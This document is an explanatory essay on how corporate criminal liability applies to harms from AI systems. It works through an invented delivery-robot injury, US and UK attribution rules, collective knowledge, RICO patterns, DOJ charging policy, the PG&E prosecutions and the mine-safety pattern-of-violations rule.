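# Single events and repeated incidents in corporate criminal liability for AI harms

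## How a company can commit a crime, and where repetition enters

Corporate criminal liability allows a court to convict a company itself, separately from its owners and employees, and to fine it or put it on probation. The doctrine developed around businesses such as railways and banks, where an employee had usually made the choice that broke the law. It is harder to apply to AI systems, because they can cause harm that no employee chose. When that happens, prosecutors often want to know whether the incident is a one-off (no similar incident is known to have come before it) or part of a pattern (several incidents that share a cause, a practice or a system).

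In an invented case, a delivery robot carrying groceries along a pavement at sunset fails to stop for a woman of seventy, knocks her over and breaks her hip. Nobody was steering it. Its maker also runs the fleet, which has 400 such robots in the city. The police learn from the company's files that a test engineer had noted that the camera sometimes fails to detect people against a low sun. The files also show that a route planner had moved the robot to a street that runs due west a week before the accident, and that a complaints clerk had filed two messages from pedestrians who had jumped aside just in time. Safety specialists call these near misses, meaning events that show the danger without causing the harm. None of the three employees had talked to the others. A prosecutor must now decide whether to charge the maker with a crime.

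### Why a court can convict a company at all

For a long time, the standard view was that a company could not commit a crime. William Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries* held that a corporation could not commit treason or felony, though its members could. American federal law abandoned that view with the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *New York Central and Hudson River Railroad Company v. United States* (1909). The railroad's published rate for carrying sugar from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds for most of the period at issue. Its traffic managers agreed to refund five cents of that, and federal law made such rebates a crime. A jury convicted the company and its assistant traffic manager. The company objected that a fine would fall on innocent shareholders and that no board of directors could authorise a crime.

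The justices started from civil law, where an employer was already liable for wrongs that an employee did in the course of the job, even against express orders. They went "only a step farther" and attributed the employee's knowledge and purpose to the company in criminal law too. They did so mainly because the company profited from the rebates, and the laws against rebates had not worked while only individuals faced punishment.

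Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is guilty of crimes its employees commit within their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The rule has always had critics. Hasnas (2010), in *The Discordance of New York Central Jazz*, calls such vicarious guilt "utterly inconsistent" with the ethics of Anglo-American criminal law and wants to abolish corporate criminal liability, but concedes that federal courts have upheld the rule ever since. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, objects more narrowly that the quality of a company's safeguards has no bearing on its guilt, because the law treats the employee's act as the company's own. The rule applies to federal crimes, but injuries on the street mostly fall under state law. Some states follow the Model Penal Code, a model statute of 1962, which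 for many crimes requires that the board or a senior manager authorised or recklessly tolerated the offence.

English law was stricter about whose crimes counted as the company's. Until December 2023, according to HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences*, a company was guilty only if the offender represented its "directing mind and will". Parliament then relaxed the test for economic crimes, so that a senior manager's offence was enough to make the company guilty. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, replaced that provision and extended the senior-manager test to every offence throughout the UK. A senior manager is an individual who plays a significant role in deciding how to run the whole or a substantial part of the organisation, or in running it. The manager must have acted within the actual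 or apparent scope of their authority.

Under the British rule, real influence matters more than job title, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke. A company can be guilty even when it was the victim of its own manager's crime, so the rule has no counterpart to the American condition about benefit. Hargreaves points out in *Section 250* that the company also cannot defend itself by proving that it had reasonable procedures in place. The robot's maker could be convicted under the US federal rule for a crime by the route planner, but under section 250 the prosecutor would probably need a crime by someone like the head of fleet operations.

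### Both rules need a guilty human

Respondeat superior and section 250 both attribute a human being's crime to the company, so neither applies if no human committed one. *New York Central* easily meets this requirement, since the traffic managers knew what they were doing when they agreed the rebates. *Operational Agency* (2026) explains that respondeat superior presupposes a culpable human agent whose intent a court can impute to the company. Slabe adds that an AI system is not an employee, "much less a senior manager", and the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* supports this by requiring a senior manager to be "an individual". Some reformers would count the AI as an employee or look for a company's intentions in its systems, and others would make it an offence to fail to prevent the harm, but none of these proposals is current law.

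So the prosecutor cannot treat the collision as the robot's assault and charge the maker with it. She has to identify a person's decision, such as releasing the software, choosing the westward street or leaving the complaints unanswered, and ask whether that person committed a crime by making it. The decision may have been made weeks or months before the injury. Whether it was a crime depends on what the person knew at the time, which is the main reason earlier incidents matter so much.

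### The ladder of mental states

Most crimes need a mental state, or mens rea, as well as an act. The possible mental states form a rough ladder, and the prosecutor's task gets easier on the way down. For the broken hip, the rungs look like this:

- Intent. Someone at the maker wanted the robot to hit a person. Gabriel Hallevy, a legal scholar whose scheme Kingston (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability*, summarises, would treat the robot as an innocent agent, like a dog whose owner orders it to attack, and the person who gave the instruction as the offender. Nothing in the files suggests this.

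- Knowledge. Someone was aware of the facts that made the conduct criminal. Where the crime consists in causing an injury, that usually means being practically certain that the injury would follow. Some regulatory crimes go further and require willfulness, which means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Deliberately avoiding the facts can count as knowing them, so a manager who told the testers to stop sending her sunset reports would not be safe.

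- Recklessness. Someone consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustified risk. It would be enough if the head of operations had read the engineer's note, understood it, and sent the robots west at sunset anyway to save a few minutes per delivery. It would not be enough that she ought to have read it.

- Criminal negligence. Nobody need have noticed the risk. The prosecutor must show that a reasonable person in that job would have noticed, and that the failure went well beyond the ordinary carelessness that leads to a civil claim for damages.

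- Strict liability. No mental state is necessary. Speeding is the usual example, so if the city sets a speed limit for pavement robots and this one broke it, the offence may be complete. US courts have largely kept strict liability for regulatory offences with modest penalties, as Slabe notes, which makes it a poor fit for a charge meant to condemn the maker for a serious injury.

Criminal cases against makers of dangerous products tend to centre on recklessness. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, describes Indiana's prosecution of Ford after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pinto cars killed three people. A single crash was enough for a charge of reckless homicide. Prosecutors argued that executives knew about the design flaw and the danger and disregarded both to save money. The jury acquitted Ford because it did not accept that what the company's people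 knew and failed to do amounted to recklessness.

### When the knowledge lies in pieces

The robot's maker could answer a charge of recklessness by arguing that no one person knew the company was sending robots that could not see properly towards pedestrians. The engineer knew about the camera, the planner knew about the street, and the clerk knew about the near misses. Prosecutors can respond with a theory called collective knowledge. Its leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston.

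On 31 occasions in 1983 and 1984, a bank customer named James McDonough withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once to a teller, each for less than $10,000. Federal law required the bank to report cash withdrawals over $10,000, but it reported none of these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew everything its employees knew within their jobs. If employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The First Circuit approved this instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among employees and should not gain a defence by doing so. On that reasoning, the robot's maker knew everything in its files.

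But the crime was a *willful* failure to report, and the judge did not let the jury find willfulness just by adding together what different employees knew. The jury had to find either that some employee had acted willfully or that the bank had shown "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The evidence included an internal memo telling every branch manager and head teller to report multiple transactions that together passed $10,000 in a day. Staff suspected that McDonough was a bookmaker. One teller testified that a head teller, Patricia Murphy, knew she should file a report and once chose not to because McDonough was "a good customer". The case is therefore weaker support for convicting a company on combined knowledge alone than its reputation suggests, since the jury heard that at least one employee had known everything that mattered. Still, the jury acquitted Murphy and the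 other head teller of aiding the offence, and convicted the bank.

Later courts have been less receptive to collective knowledge, at least in civil cases. In *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a case about false claims for government money, the D.C. Circuit threw out a $6.49 million verdict because the jury had received a collective-knowledge instruction, according to Gibson Dunn (2011). The court objected to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge", a phrase quoted in Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010). In *Jackson v. Abernathy*, a securities case about surgical gowns, another federal appeals court required a link between the employees who knew of the misconduct and the company's false statements, as Proskauer's *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements*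 explains.

Neither decision overrules the Boston court, and both depend on the wording of civil fraud law, but the objection seems at least as strong against a charge of recklessness. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a risk, and three employees who each know one innocent fact have not done that. Pooling their knowledge helps more with criminal negligence, where the prosecutor can argue that a reasonable maker would have put the facts together. It barely helps under section 250, where one senior manager must have committed the whole offence.

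A first injury can change this, because someone at the maker will probably then combine the test log, the route map and the complaints into a single report, and someone senior will read it. If another robot hits another pedestrian at sunset a month later, the prosecutor can name a person who knew of the danger and no longer needs to rely on collective knowledge.

### Where repetition enters

Most crimes need only one event. In *New York Central* the railroad argued that its rebates were a single continuing crime because they all flowed from one agreement. The justices held that the offence was complete each time the company paid a rebate. Each further payment was therefore another crime the government could charge. The jury had convicted on six counts, and the fine was $18,000 on each, or $108,000 in total. Likewise, if the head of operations recklessly caused one broken hip, that offence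 is complete. A rule that the maker commits no crime until its robots have hurt several people would change the law. Courts and prosecutors already routinely treat repetition as evidence of what somebody knew, as a reason for a heavier sentence, and as a reason to bring charges.

There are exceptions in which repetition is an element of the crime, meaning the prosecutor must prove it to convict. The best known is the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act of 1970, or RICO, which Congress aimed mainly at organised crime but worded broadly enough to cover ordinary businesses. It punishes certain dealings with a business or other organisation through a "pattern of racketeering activity". A pattern requires at least two crimes from a statutory list within ten years, though two may not be enough. In *H. J. Inc. v. Northwestern Bell Telephone Co.* (1989), a civil suit by customers who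 accused a telephone company of bribing the officials who set its rates, the U.S. Supreme Court read "pattern" to require "continuity plus relationship".

Relationship means that the crimes have similar purposes, results, participants, victims or methods, or some other feature that connects them. A prosecutor can prove continuity by showing either related crimes over a substantial period or a threat that the crimes will continue. A few weeks or months is not a substantial period. A threat can exist, for instance, because the crimes are a regular way of conducting an otherwise legitimate business.

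A robot that breaks a hip by accident has not committed any of the crimes on the list, so the accident does not expose its maker to RICO liability. Repeatedly defrauding customers about the robots' safety could, since the list includes mail and wire fraud. RICO's pattern test is still the most careful account in American law of what makes several incidents a pattern, and it applies quite well to AI harms. Five sunset collisions involving the same camera fault are related, but a collision and a battery fire probably are not. Five collisions in three weeks followed by a recall would lack continuity, but far fewer might be enough if the maker's regular practice were to release each update untested and wait for complaints.

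In rejecting a lower court's demand for several separate "schemes", the U.S. Supreme Court also observed that the number of schemes depends on how generally one describes the conduct. Whether incidents form a pattern depends on the description in the same way, and no definition removes this difficulty. If the description is "robots hurt pedestrians", all the maker's incidents are alike, but if it is "the camera fails in low sun", perhaps two of them are.

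To convict the Bank of New England of felonies, the government also had to prove a pattern. A willful failure to report was ordinarily a misdemeanour with a maximum fine of $1,000. It became a felony, with a maximum fine of $500,000, if it was part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The trial judge told the jury that one transaction is not a pattern and "two may not be either". The First Circuit held that once the government had proved the pattern, each of the 31 failures was a separate felony. A legislature could write an AI offence in the same way, so that a single violation is a crime and becomes a more serious one if it is part of a pattern.

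Repetition as evidence of mens rea is older and far more common. In *John Gund Brewing Co*, an early federal appeal decision, an agent kept making illegal sales despite his employer's instructions not to. The judges thought a jury should decide whether the employer had given those instructions in good faith, or whether the sales had been so many, or had gone on so long, that the employer must have known and "closed his eyes to them".

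A California case comes closer to the robot, because the animals that did the harm had no guilty mind. Marjorie Knoller's two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of their apartment building. Just Security counts about 30 earlier incidents in which the dogs had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs, and repeated warnings from neighbours and professionals. The jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder, and the case went through several rounds of appeal. The state's highest court held that the charge required awareness of endangering another person's life. The prosecution concerned a single death, and the earlier incidents helped to show what Knoller knew when she took the dogs out unmuzzled, though the warnings alone might have shown much of that.

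A company's conduct after an incident can also be evidence. The Bank of New England learned in August 1984 that investigators were looking into McDonough's withdrawals, yet it filed no reports on them until May 1985, after a grand jury subpoena. The First Circuit let the jury treat that delay as evidence of the bank's attitude during the earlier months, partly because the bank claimed to have made an innocent mistake. If the robot's maker reads the report on the first injury and changes nothing, it weakens its defence for the first injury as well as the second.

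Repeated warnings about a danger can establish that a company was reckless, but they are much weaker proof that it wanted the result. In 2014 the US Department of Justice charged FedEx over shipments for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that federal agencies and Congress had told the company several times that the practice was unlawful. The department dropped the case without explanation four days into the trial, after the judge reportedly doubted that it could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended their illegal distribution.

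A court decides guilt before sentencing, so at sentencing repetition can only add to the punishment. The law that created RICO also contained a scheme, since partly repealed, for longer sentences where a defendant had committed an earlier felony as part of a pattern of criminal conduct. The U.S. Supreme Court borrowed that scheme's definition of a pattern for RICO's "relationship" requirement, but the definition had no separate requirement of continuity. Congress therefore set a looser test for a pattern that would lengthen a sentence than for one that would support a racketeering conviction.

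The last place where repetition can enter is charging discretion, a prosecutor's freedom not to charge a crime she could prove. No statute requires the prosecutor in the robot case to wait for a second broken hip. She may well wait anyway and leave the first injury to the woman's civil claim and the city's regulator. She may treat the company's record as one reason among several for charging it later.

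## What charging guidelines say about repetition, with three decisions on Pacific Gas and Electric

The US Department of Justice gives federal prosecutors written guidance on how to use that freedom. Before charging a company, they are supposed to weigh eleven factors in the *Principles of Federal Prosecution Of Business Organizations*, a chapter of the department's handbook, the Justice Manual, as well as the questions that apply to any suspect, such as whether the evidence would hold up at trial. Two of the eleven deal with repetition: how pervasive the wrongdoing was inside the company, and the company's history of misconduct. Others include the seriousness of the offence, the company's cooperation, the state of its compliance programme (its system for preventing and catching violations), and whether a civil or regulatory penalty would be enough.

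The factors have no fixed weights, and one can override all the rest. An offence may be serious enough to justify charges regardless of the other factors, so a company with a clean record can still be charged after one grave event. The chapter is internal guidance that companies cannot enforce in court, and it does not bind a local prosecutor like the one in the robot case.

### The rogue employee

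The Justice Manual comes closest to exempting one-offs in a passage on "the single isolated act of a rogue employee". Respondeat superior would make the company guilty of that act, but the Justice Department tells prosecutors that charging the company may not be appropriate, particularly if it has a robust compliance programme. However, prosecutors may charge a company even for fairly minor misconduct if a large number of employees took part, everyone in a particular role did, or senior management condoned it.

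Pervasiveness depends mainly on how many people were involved and how senior they were. The Department of Justice calls management's role the most important consideration, and it cites a comment in the federal sentencing rules that fewer people need to be involved if they had more authority. A single decision can therefore be pervasive if the chief executive made it and the heads of three departments went along with it. A night-shift technician who falsifies the same log fifty times might still be considered a lone rogue employee. The department relied on this factor in Boeing's favour when it agreed to defer prosecution over the 737 MAX in 2021.

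This test is hard to apply to AI systems. If the delivery robot's camera cannot see people against a low sun, all 400 robots have the fault until somebody changes the software, yet perhaps only one engineer and one planner did anything questionable. A defence lawyer could fairly call that isolated. A prosecutor could answer that the passage is about an employee who departs from what the company normally does, and that the robots were doing exactly what the company had deployed them to do. The prosecutor's reading seems better, but nobody wrote the passage with software in mind.

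### What goes into a company's history

The department considers a company's record because it believes a company, like a person, should learn from its mistakes. Prosecutors should consider earlier criminal, civil and regulatory actions, in the US and abroad, and ask the company for a list of its criminal resolutions over the past ten years. Resolutions include guilty pleas and settlements such as deferred prosecution agreements, in which prosecutors file charges but drop them if the company meets conditions for a set time. Prosecutors should give the most weight to recent US criminal resolutions and to conduct by the same people or under the same management. Criminal resolutions more than ten years old generally count for less, as do civil and regulatory ones more than five years old.

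Prosecutors also ask whether the earlier conduct was of the same kind, involved the same personnel or "shared the same root cause". The root-cause test is useful for AI harms because two failures that look different can come from one decision, such as skipping testing before an update. Prosecutors then consider whether the company was on probation at the time, and whether both episodes reflect wider weaknesses in its compliance culture.

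Under the guidance, prosecutors should compare the record of a company in a highly regulated industry with those of similar companies, since a large bank or drug maker will collect some regulatory actions however careful it is. The guidance has no matching adjustment for industries that regulators hardly watch, where a company may have a clean record only because no authority had the power or staff to act against it. For makers of new AI systems, records that look too clean because of weak oversight are probably a bigger problem than records that look too bad because of close oversight.

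It also means that an incident is not necessarily part of the company's enforcement history. The complaints file records two pedestrians who jumped out of the robot's way, but neither those incidents nor the engineer's note about the camera is part of that history. A letter from the city's regulator about either would carry more weight under the guidance, because the Department of Justice says that prosecution may be particularly appropriate where a company had received non-criminal guidance, warnings or sanctions and then failed to take adequate action or carried on as before. A prosecutor will still want the internal documents, because they bear on what the company's people knew and how well its compliance programme worked.

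### How the rules on repeat offenders changed in 2025 and 2026

In 2022 Lisa Monaco, then the Justice Department's second-ranking official, said that 10% to 20% of corporate criminal resolutions involved repeat offenders. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Monaco Memo Reverberates in SEC Approach* (2022) reports that she warned companies against treating such resolutions as a cost of doing business. The current Justice Manual still disfavours successive deferred prosecution or non-prosecution agreements for the same company. In a non-prosecution agreement, prosecutors agree not to pursue charges if the company meets conditions. Before offering a company another agreement of either kind, prosecutors need written approval from a senior official and must notify the Deputy Attorney General's office, normally at least ten business days ahead.

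Since then the Department of Justice has done more to reward companies that report their own misconduct. In its *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* of May 2025, the department's Criminal Division committed not to prosecute a company that reported itself, cooperated fully and fixed the problem, provided there were no aggravating circumstances. One such circumstance was that the same entity had, in the previous five years, been convicted or settled a criminal case over similar misconduct.

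On 10 March 2026 the Department of Justice extended the approach to all its corporate criminal cases except antitrust. Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) quotes the new wording on repeat offenders, which counts an earlier criminal case if it is less than five years old or was "based on similar misconduct". The law firm points out that a similar offence now counts however old it is. Read literally, the wording is also broader for recent criminal cases, which seem to count even if they involved unrelated misconduct.

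The change is less severe than it sounds, because prosecutors can still decline to charge a repeat offender after weighing the aggravating circumstances against its disclosure, cooperation and corrective action. If they decide its record calls for a criminal resolution, the company normally gets a non-prosecution agreement of under three years, with no outside monitor and at least 50% off the low end of the fine range. Only "particularly egregious or multiple aggravating circumstances" rule out these terms.

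Suppose there is a federal crime to report, and the robot's maker reports the broken hip and the test engineer's note to the department. The maker has no earlier criminal case, so the repeat-offender clause does not apply. But severe harm is a separate aggravating circumstance, which can apply to a first offense. According to Paul, Weiss, a disclosure made only to a regulator, or to state or local government, generally does not qualify.

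### Britain and the Food and Drug Administration

British prosecutors can count a company's record for or against charging it. The Crown Prosecution Service and the Serious Fraud Office reissued their joint guidance in August 2025. Comsure's *CPS SFO issues an updated joint corporate prosecutions guidance* lists a history of similar conduct, an ineffective compliance programme and a failure to self-report among the factors in favour of prosecution. Kingsley Napley (2025) lists having no history of similar conduct or enforcement action among the factors against. The revision also made significant harm to victims a factor in favour for the first time, according to Ropes & Gray's *UK Authorities Revamp Joint Corporate Prosecution Guidance*, so here too a single event can weigh heavily even if the company has no record of similar conduct.

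The Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* would not govern some of the AI cases that people worry about most. It excludes corporate manslaughter, which has its own guidance, and prosecutions that specialist agencies such as the Health and Safety Executive bring under their own statutes. If a robot killed someone in Leeds, the prosecutor would probably have to start from a different document.

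Under the Park doctrine, named after a U.S. Supreme Court decision, a company official with responsibility for a violation of food and drug law can be guilty of a misdemeanour without intending it, knowing about it or even being negligent. Because no mental state is required, nearly everything depends on whom the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) chooses to pursue. Under FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual* (2021), staff should consider the official's position and power to prevent the violation, along with other factors, including whether the violation was serious, obvious or widespread, whether it harmed or could harm the public, and whether it reflects "a pattern of illegal behavior and/or failure to heed prior warnings".

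Under that "and/or", a single ignored warning can suffice without a pattern. The agency used to give repetition more weight. Under an earlier edition of the manual, FDA's *Prosecution*, staff recommending charges ordinarily had to show "a continuous or repeated course of violative conduct", for instance with counts from two or more inspections. The stated reason was that the agency normally sought criminal penalties only where it could prove an earlier warning or other notice. Repeated violations helped to persuade the prosecutor, judge and jury that the company had known about the problem and had not corrected it. The rule had exceptions for fraud, danger to health, and gross, flagrant or intentional violations.

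The newer manual keeps much of that logic. Unless a violation endangers health or is intentional, gross or flagrant, the FDA prefers to let people correct it voluntarily first. Proof that they had notice strengthens any later case. Once someone has a misdemeanour conviction under the Act, any further violation is a felony, even without proof of intent to defraud or mislead.

Current federal policy may make warnings even more valuable. In May 2025 President Trump issued an executive order against "overcriminalization" in federal regulations. The FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, responded with a general policy on when to refer violations for prosecution, which Reed Smith's *HHS announces policy on criminal referrals for regulatory violations* describes. A year later the department published an inventory of its criminal regulatory offences, HHS (2026), which lists seven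 strict-liability FDA offences and states that enforcement should prioritise "intentional, knowing, or willful misconduct". An ignored letter from an inspector is one of the simplest ways to prove that a violation was knowing.

### Points for a record

None of these charging guidelines sets a number of incidents. The federal sentencing guidelines do, but they apply only after conviction and count official findings. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 8*, a judge first works out a base fine, which is generally the greatest of the gain from the offence, the loss it caused and an amount in a table. The judge then gives the company a culpability score. Under the Commission's *2010 Federal Sentencing Guidelines Manual* (2010), every company starts with 5 points and gains or loses points from there.

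A company gets one extra point if it committed any part of the new offence less than ten years after a criminal adjudication for similar misconduct, and two if the gap was less than five years. Civil or administrative findings can have the same effect, but only if they cover at least two separate instances of similar misconduct. Those findings must fall within the same ten-year or five-year period, according to the commentary in Justia's *Determining the Fine*.

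The score sets a multiplier. At 5 points the fine range is 1 to 2 times the base fine, and at 7 points it is 1.4 to 2.8 times. If the base fine is $10 million and nothing else changes the score, a recent similar conviction raises the range from $10–20 million to $14–28 million. Involvement by top management can add up to five points in a very large company, while the company's record can add at most two. The guidelines, like the Justice Manual, give more weight to who took part than to whether it had happened before.

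### San Bruno, 2010

Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) supplies gas and electricity to much of northern and central California. Prosecutors have brought criminal charges against it over four disasters in ten years. Three of those cases show how the considerations in the guidelines arise when one company is charged repeatedly. County district attorneys, who are not bound by the federal guidelines, prosecuted two of the three.

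On 9 September 2010 a PG&E gas transmission pipeline exploded under a residential neighbourhood in San Bruno, south of San Francisco. The explosion killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates pipeline accidents, traced the rupture to a defective seam weld in a section of pipe installed in 1956. PG&E's records wrongly listed that section as seamless.

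Federal prosecutors charged PG&E with knowingly and willfully breaking pipeline safety rules and with obstructing the Safety Board's investigation, but not with causing the deaths. In August 2016 a jury convicted it of obstruction and five safety violations, and acquitted it on six other counts. The safety convictions concerned the way PG&E gathered information about its older pipes, identified threats to them and decided which to inspect. The company would have been guilty of these offences even if no pipe had burst. The explosion prompted the investigation, but the charges were based on years of earlier neglect, and prosecutors did not need to show that the company had a criminal record.

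In January 2017 Judge Thelton Henderson fined PG&E $3 million, the maximum of $500,000 on each of six counts. Prosecutors had sought a fine of up to $562 million under a law that ties fines to the offender's gain or the victims' loss, but they dropped it while the jury was deliberating. The judge also imposed five years of probation, an outside monitor, 10,000 hours of community service and an advertising campaign to publicise the company's conviction.

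### The Camp Fire, 2018

Less than two years into that probation, on 8 November 2018, a worn metal hook holding up a high-voltage line broke on a PG&E transmission tower in Butte County. The tower was about a century old. The line fell and threw sparks into dry vegetation, starting the Camp Fire, which destroyed most of the town of Paradise and killed 85 people.

In June 2020 PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully causing a fire. All the counts came from one fire, which started when a single hook on a power line failed. California charges manslaughter separately for each victim, so the number of counts isn't evidence of a pattern. A self-driving car that killed several people in a bus queue could lead to a long indictment in the same way.

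Manslaughter of this kind requires criminal negligence in California, so the fire alone could not have made PG&E guilty. The district attorney alleged that the company had failed for years to properly inspect and maintain an ageing line. The San Bruno conviction was not an element of the offence, and he could have brought the same charges against a company with no criminal record.

Whether the earlier case counted as similar under the Justice Manual depends on how broadly it is described. It has little to do with a broken hook if it is described as a case about gas pipeline records, but the two cases have nearly the same root cause if the description is "failing to find out the condition of very old equipment before it kills someone". The broader description seems fair here because it covers a failure that managers could have fixed across both businesses after 2010. The company was also still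 on probation, which the manual treats as relevant whichever description is used.

PG&E's fine for the Camp Fire was about $3.5 million, again the most the law allowed. The company's annual revenue was around $17 billion. The district attorney charged no individuals. The financial harm to PG&E came from civil liability. It had filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 and later agreed to a settlement with fire victims that it valued at $13.5 billion.

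### The Zogg Fire, 2020

On 27 September 2020 a pine tree fell on a PG&E line in Shasta County and started the Zogg Fire, which killed four people. A year later the county's district attorney filed 31 charges, including four of manslaughter. She alleged that workers had marked the tree for removal in 2018 and that PG&E had never removed it. Her case therefore rested on a warning about that specific tree. Such a warning is much closer to the engineer's note in the robot case than to a general complaint about ageing equipment.

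By then PG&E had convictions over two disasters, and it was on probation when the fire started. Despite that record, the third prosecution ended without a conviction. In May 2023 the court dismissed the charges, and PG&E, which denied having committed a crime, agreed to a civil settlement of $50 million, more than seven times the criminal fines for San Bruno and the Camp Fire combined. In April 2022, prosecutors in six counties, including Shasta, had similarly accepted civil settlements totaling about $55 million over the 2019 Kincade Fire and the 2021 Dixie Fire. As part of the deal, Sonoma County's district attorney dropped criminal charges over the Kincade Fire. Because a company cannot go to prison, prosecutors may get more from it through a settlement than through a conviction, but a settlement does not establish guilt.

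### Whether the conviction changed anything

Judge William Alsup, who took over PG&E's probation after Henderson retired, tried to use the probation to prevent fires. In 2019 he ordered the company to comply with the rules on clearing trees near its power lines and barred it from paying dividends until it did. When the probation ended in January 2022, he wrote that the attempt to rehabilitate PG&E had failed and that the company remained "a continuing menace to California". By his count, PG&E had started at least 31 wildfires during the five-year probation, and 113 people had died.

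That is strong evidence that the San Bruno conviction did not make PG&E safe, but weaker evidence that it had no effect. The original sentence was aimed at gas pipelines, and no PG&E pipeline caused a comparable disaster during the probation. The wildfires came from the electricity business, in years of severe drought, and it is impossible to know how many there would have been without court supervision. In 2021 PG&E began setting many of its power lines to shut off within a fraction of a second if something touched them, and it reported that fires on those lines fell by about two-thirds the following year. But this came more than four years after the San Bruno sentence and after the bankruptcy, so it is hard to give the conviction much credit.

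## The US mine-safety rule that depends on a pattern of violations

American mining law goes further than any of these guidelines by attaching a separate sanction to a pattern of violations. Section 104(e) of the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977 lets inspectors close parts of a mine once its operator has shown a pattern of serious violations. The sanction is regulatory, so inspectors need not prove a mental state, and a finding is not a criminal conviction. Regulators have been trying to make the provision work for almost fifty years, and most of the problems they have had could recur in a law that counted AI incidents.

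Congress wrote the provision after two explosions at the Scotia mine in eastern Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors in March 1976. Inspectors had repeatedly cited Scotia for the same serious violations, which the operator would correct and then let recur, according to *Pattern of Violations* (2013), in which the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) explained its latest revision of the rule. An operator could therefore comply with every citation and still run a very dangerous mine.

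### How a pattern notice works

Only "significant and substantial" violations count. MSHA's *Pattern of Violations (POV)* (2021) defines these as violations reasonably likely to result in a serious injury or illness. At least once a year, MSHA compares each mine's record over the previous 12 months with two sets of criteria. To meet the first set, a mine must have all of the following:

- at least 50 serious violations
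- either eight or more serious violations per 100 hours of inspection, or a finding of high negligence or reckless disregard in at least a quarter of them
- at least 0.5 "elevated" citations and orders per 100 hours of inspection, a category that covers failing to fix an earlier violation, unwarrantable failure to comply, untrained miners and imminent danger
- a worse score for the severity of its injuries than the figure for all mines of its type

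The second set has only two requirements, 100 serious violations and 40 elevated citations and orders. A mine with 49 serious violations meets neither set, however bad those violations were.

When a mine meets either set of criteria, MSHA considers mitigating circumstances, such as an approved corrective programme that is already reducing violations, before deciding whether to issue a pattern notice. If MSHA issues the notice and finds another serious violation within 90 days, it must order miners out of the affected area until the operator fixes the problem. Every later serious violation brings another order. The notice ends when 90 days pass without an order, or when an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violation. A clean inspection is difficult for an underground coal mine to achieve. MSHA (2013) reported that only 24% of regular inspections of such mines in 2010, 2011 and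 early 2012 found no serious violation.

The violations in a pattern do not have to be related. Until 2013 MSHA looked for repeated violations of one standard, repeated violations of standards about the same hazard, or repeated violations caused by unwarrantable failure to comply. Some commenters wanted the new rule to require a similar connection, but MSHA refused because several different violations often contribute to one dangerous situation. RICO, as the US Supreme Court reads it, would require the violations to be connected. At a mine, the connection may be that management doesn't look for hazards, but a very large mine could also reach 100 violations a year mainly because of its size, which the second set of criteria doesn't adjust for.

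### Thirty-two years without a successful case

MSHA took nearly 13 years to turn section 104(e) into a regulation. The 1990 regulation added two restrictions that were not in the Act. MSHA could count only final citations, which the operator could no longer contest, and it had to warn an operator about a "potential" pattern before finding an actual one. For almost 17 years afterwards, district offices used their own methods to review mines and issued no pattern notices, according to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010).

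In 2007 MSHA began screening mines with a computer program. Five screenings by September 2009 identified 89 mines. Managers removed 21 of them from the list, ten solely because MSHA had limited the number of mines, for example to three per district, to save staff time. The other 68 received warnings. After follow-up inspections, district managers recommended pattern notices for nine, and MSHA enforced the sanction against none of them. In five of the nine cases, the department's lawyers or the independent commission that hears mine-safety appeals had modified citations before a notice went out. MSHA issued one notice, in 2008, but did not enforce it after the commission modified some of the citations behind it. A finding based on a count of violations can fail because a few citations are modified, even if nobody disputes that the mine is badly run.

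### Upper Big Branch

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in Montcoal, West Virginia, killed 29 miners. The mine belonged to a subsidiary of Massey Energy. Eight days later MSHA disclosed that an error in its screening program had kept the mine off the latest list of potential pattern violators. Eight citations made the difference between a warning and no warning, according to Insurance Journal (2010). Joseph Main, the head of MSHA, said the error had no impact on the disaster because the mine had cut its violations by nearly 65% even without a warning.

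Main had an obvious interest in saying so, but if he was right, the rule was more at fault than the programmer. A mine that received a warning could avoid a pattern notice by cutting its rate of serious violations by 30%. On Main's figure, Upper Big Branch would probably have received a warning, cut its rate by well over 30% and avoided a pattern notice, and the explosion would still have happened.

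The auditors found three more errors in the program's logic. When they ran a corrected version on data from May 2010, it listed 16 coal mines. MSHA's version had listed 12, missing five mines and wrongly including one. The auditors also found that the published criteria required "at least" 20 serious violations for an underground mine, while the spreadsheet required more than 20. MSHA replied that the spreadsheet was right and the published version had been wrong since 2007, so for three years operators had not known the exact threshold.

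These errors mattered much less than the restriction to final citations. When the auditors removed that restriction from the program, the list grew from 16 mines to 91. Commenters had warned MSHA before 1990 that operators would contest every serious citation to delay a finding. MSHA kept the restriction anyway, because it thought such a severe sanction required clear notice of which citations would count.

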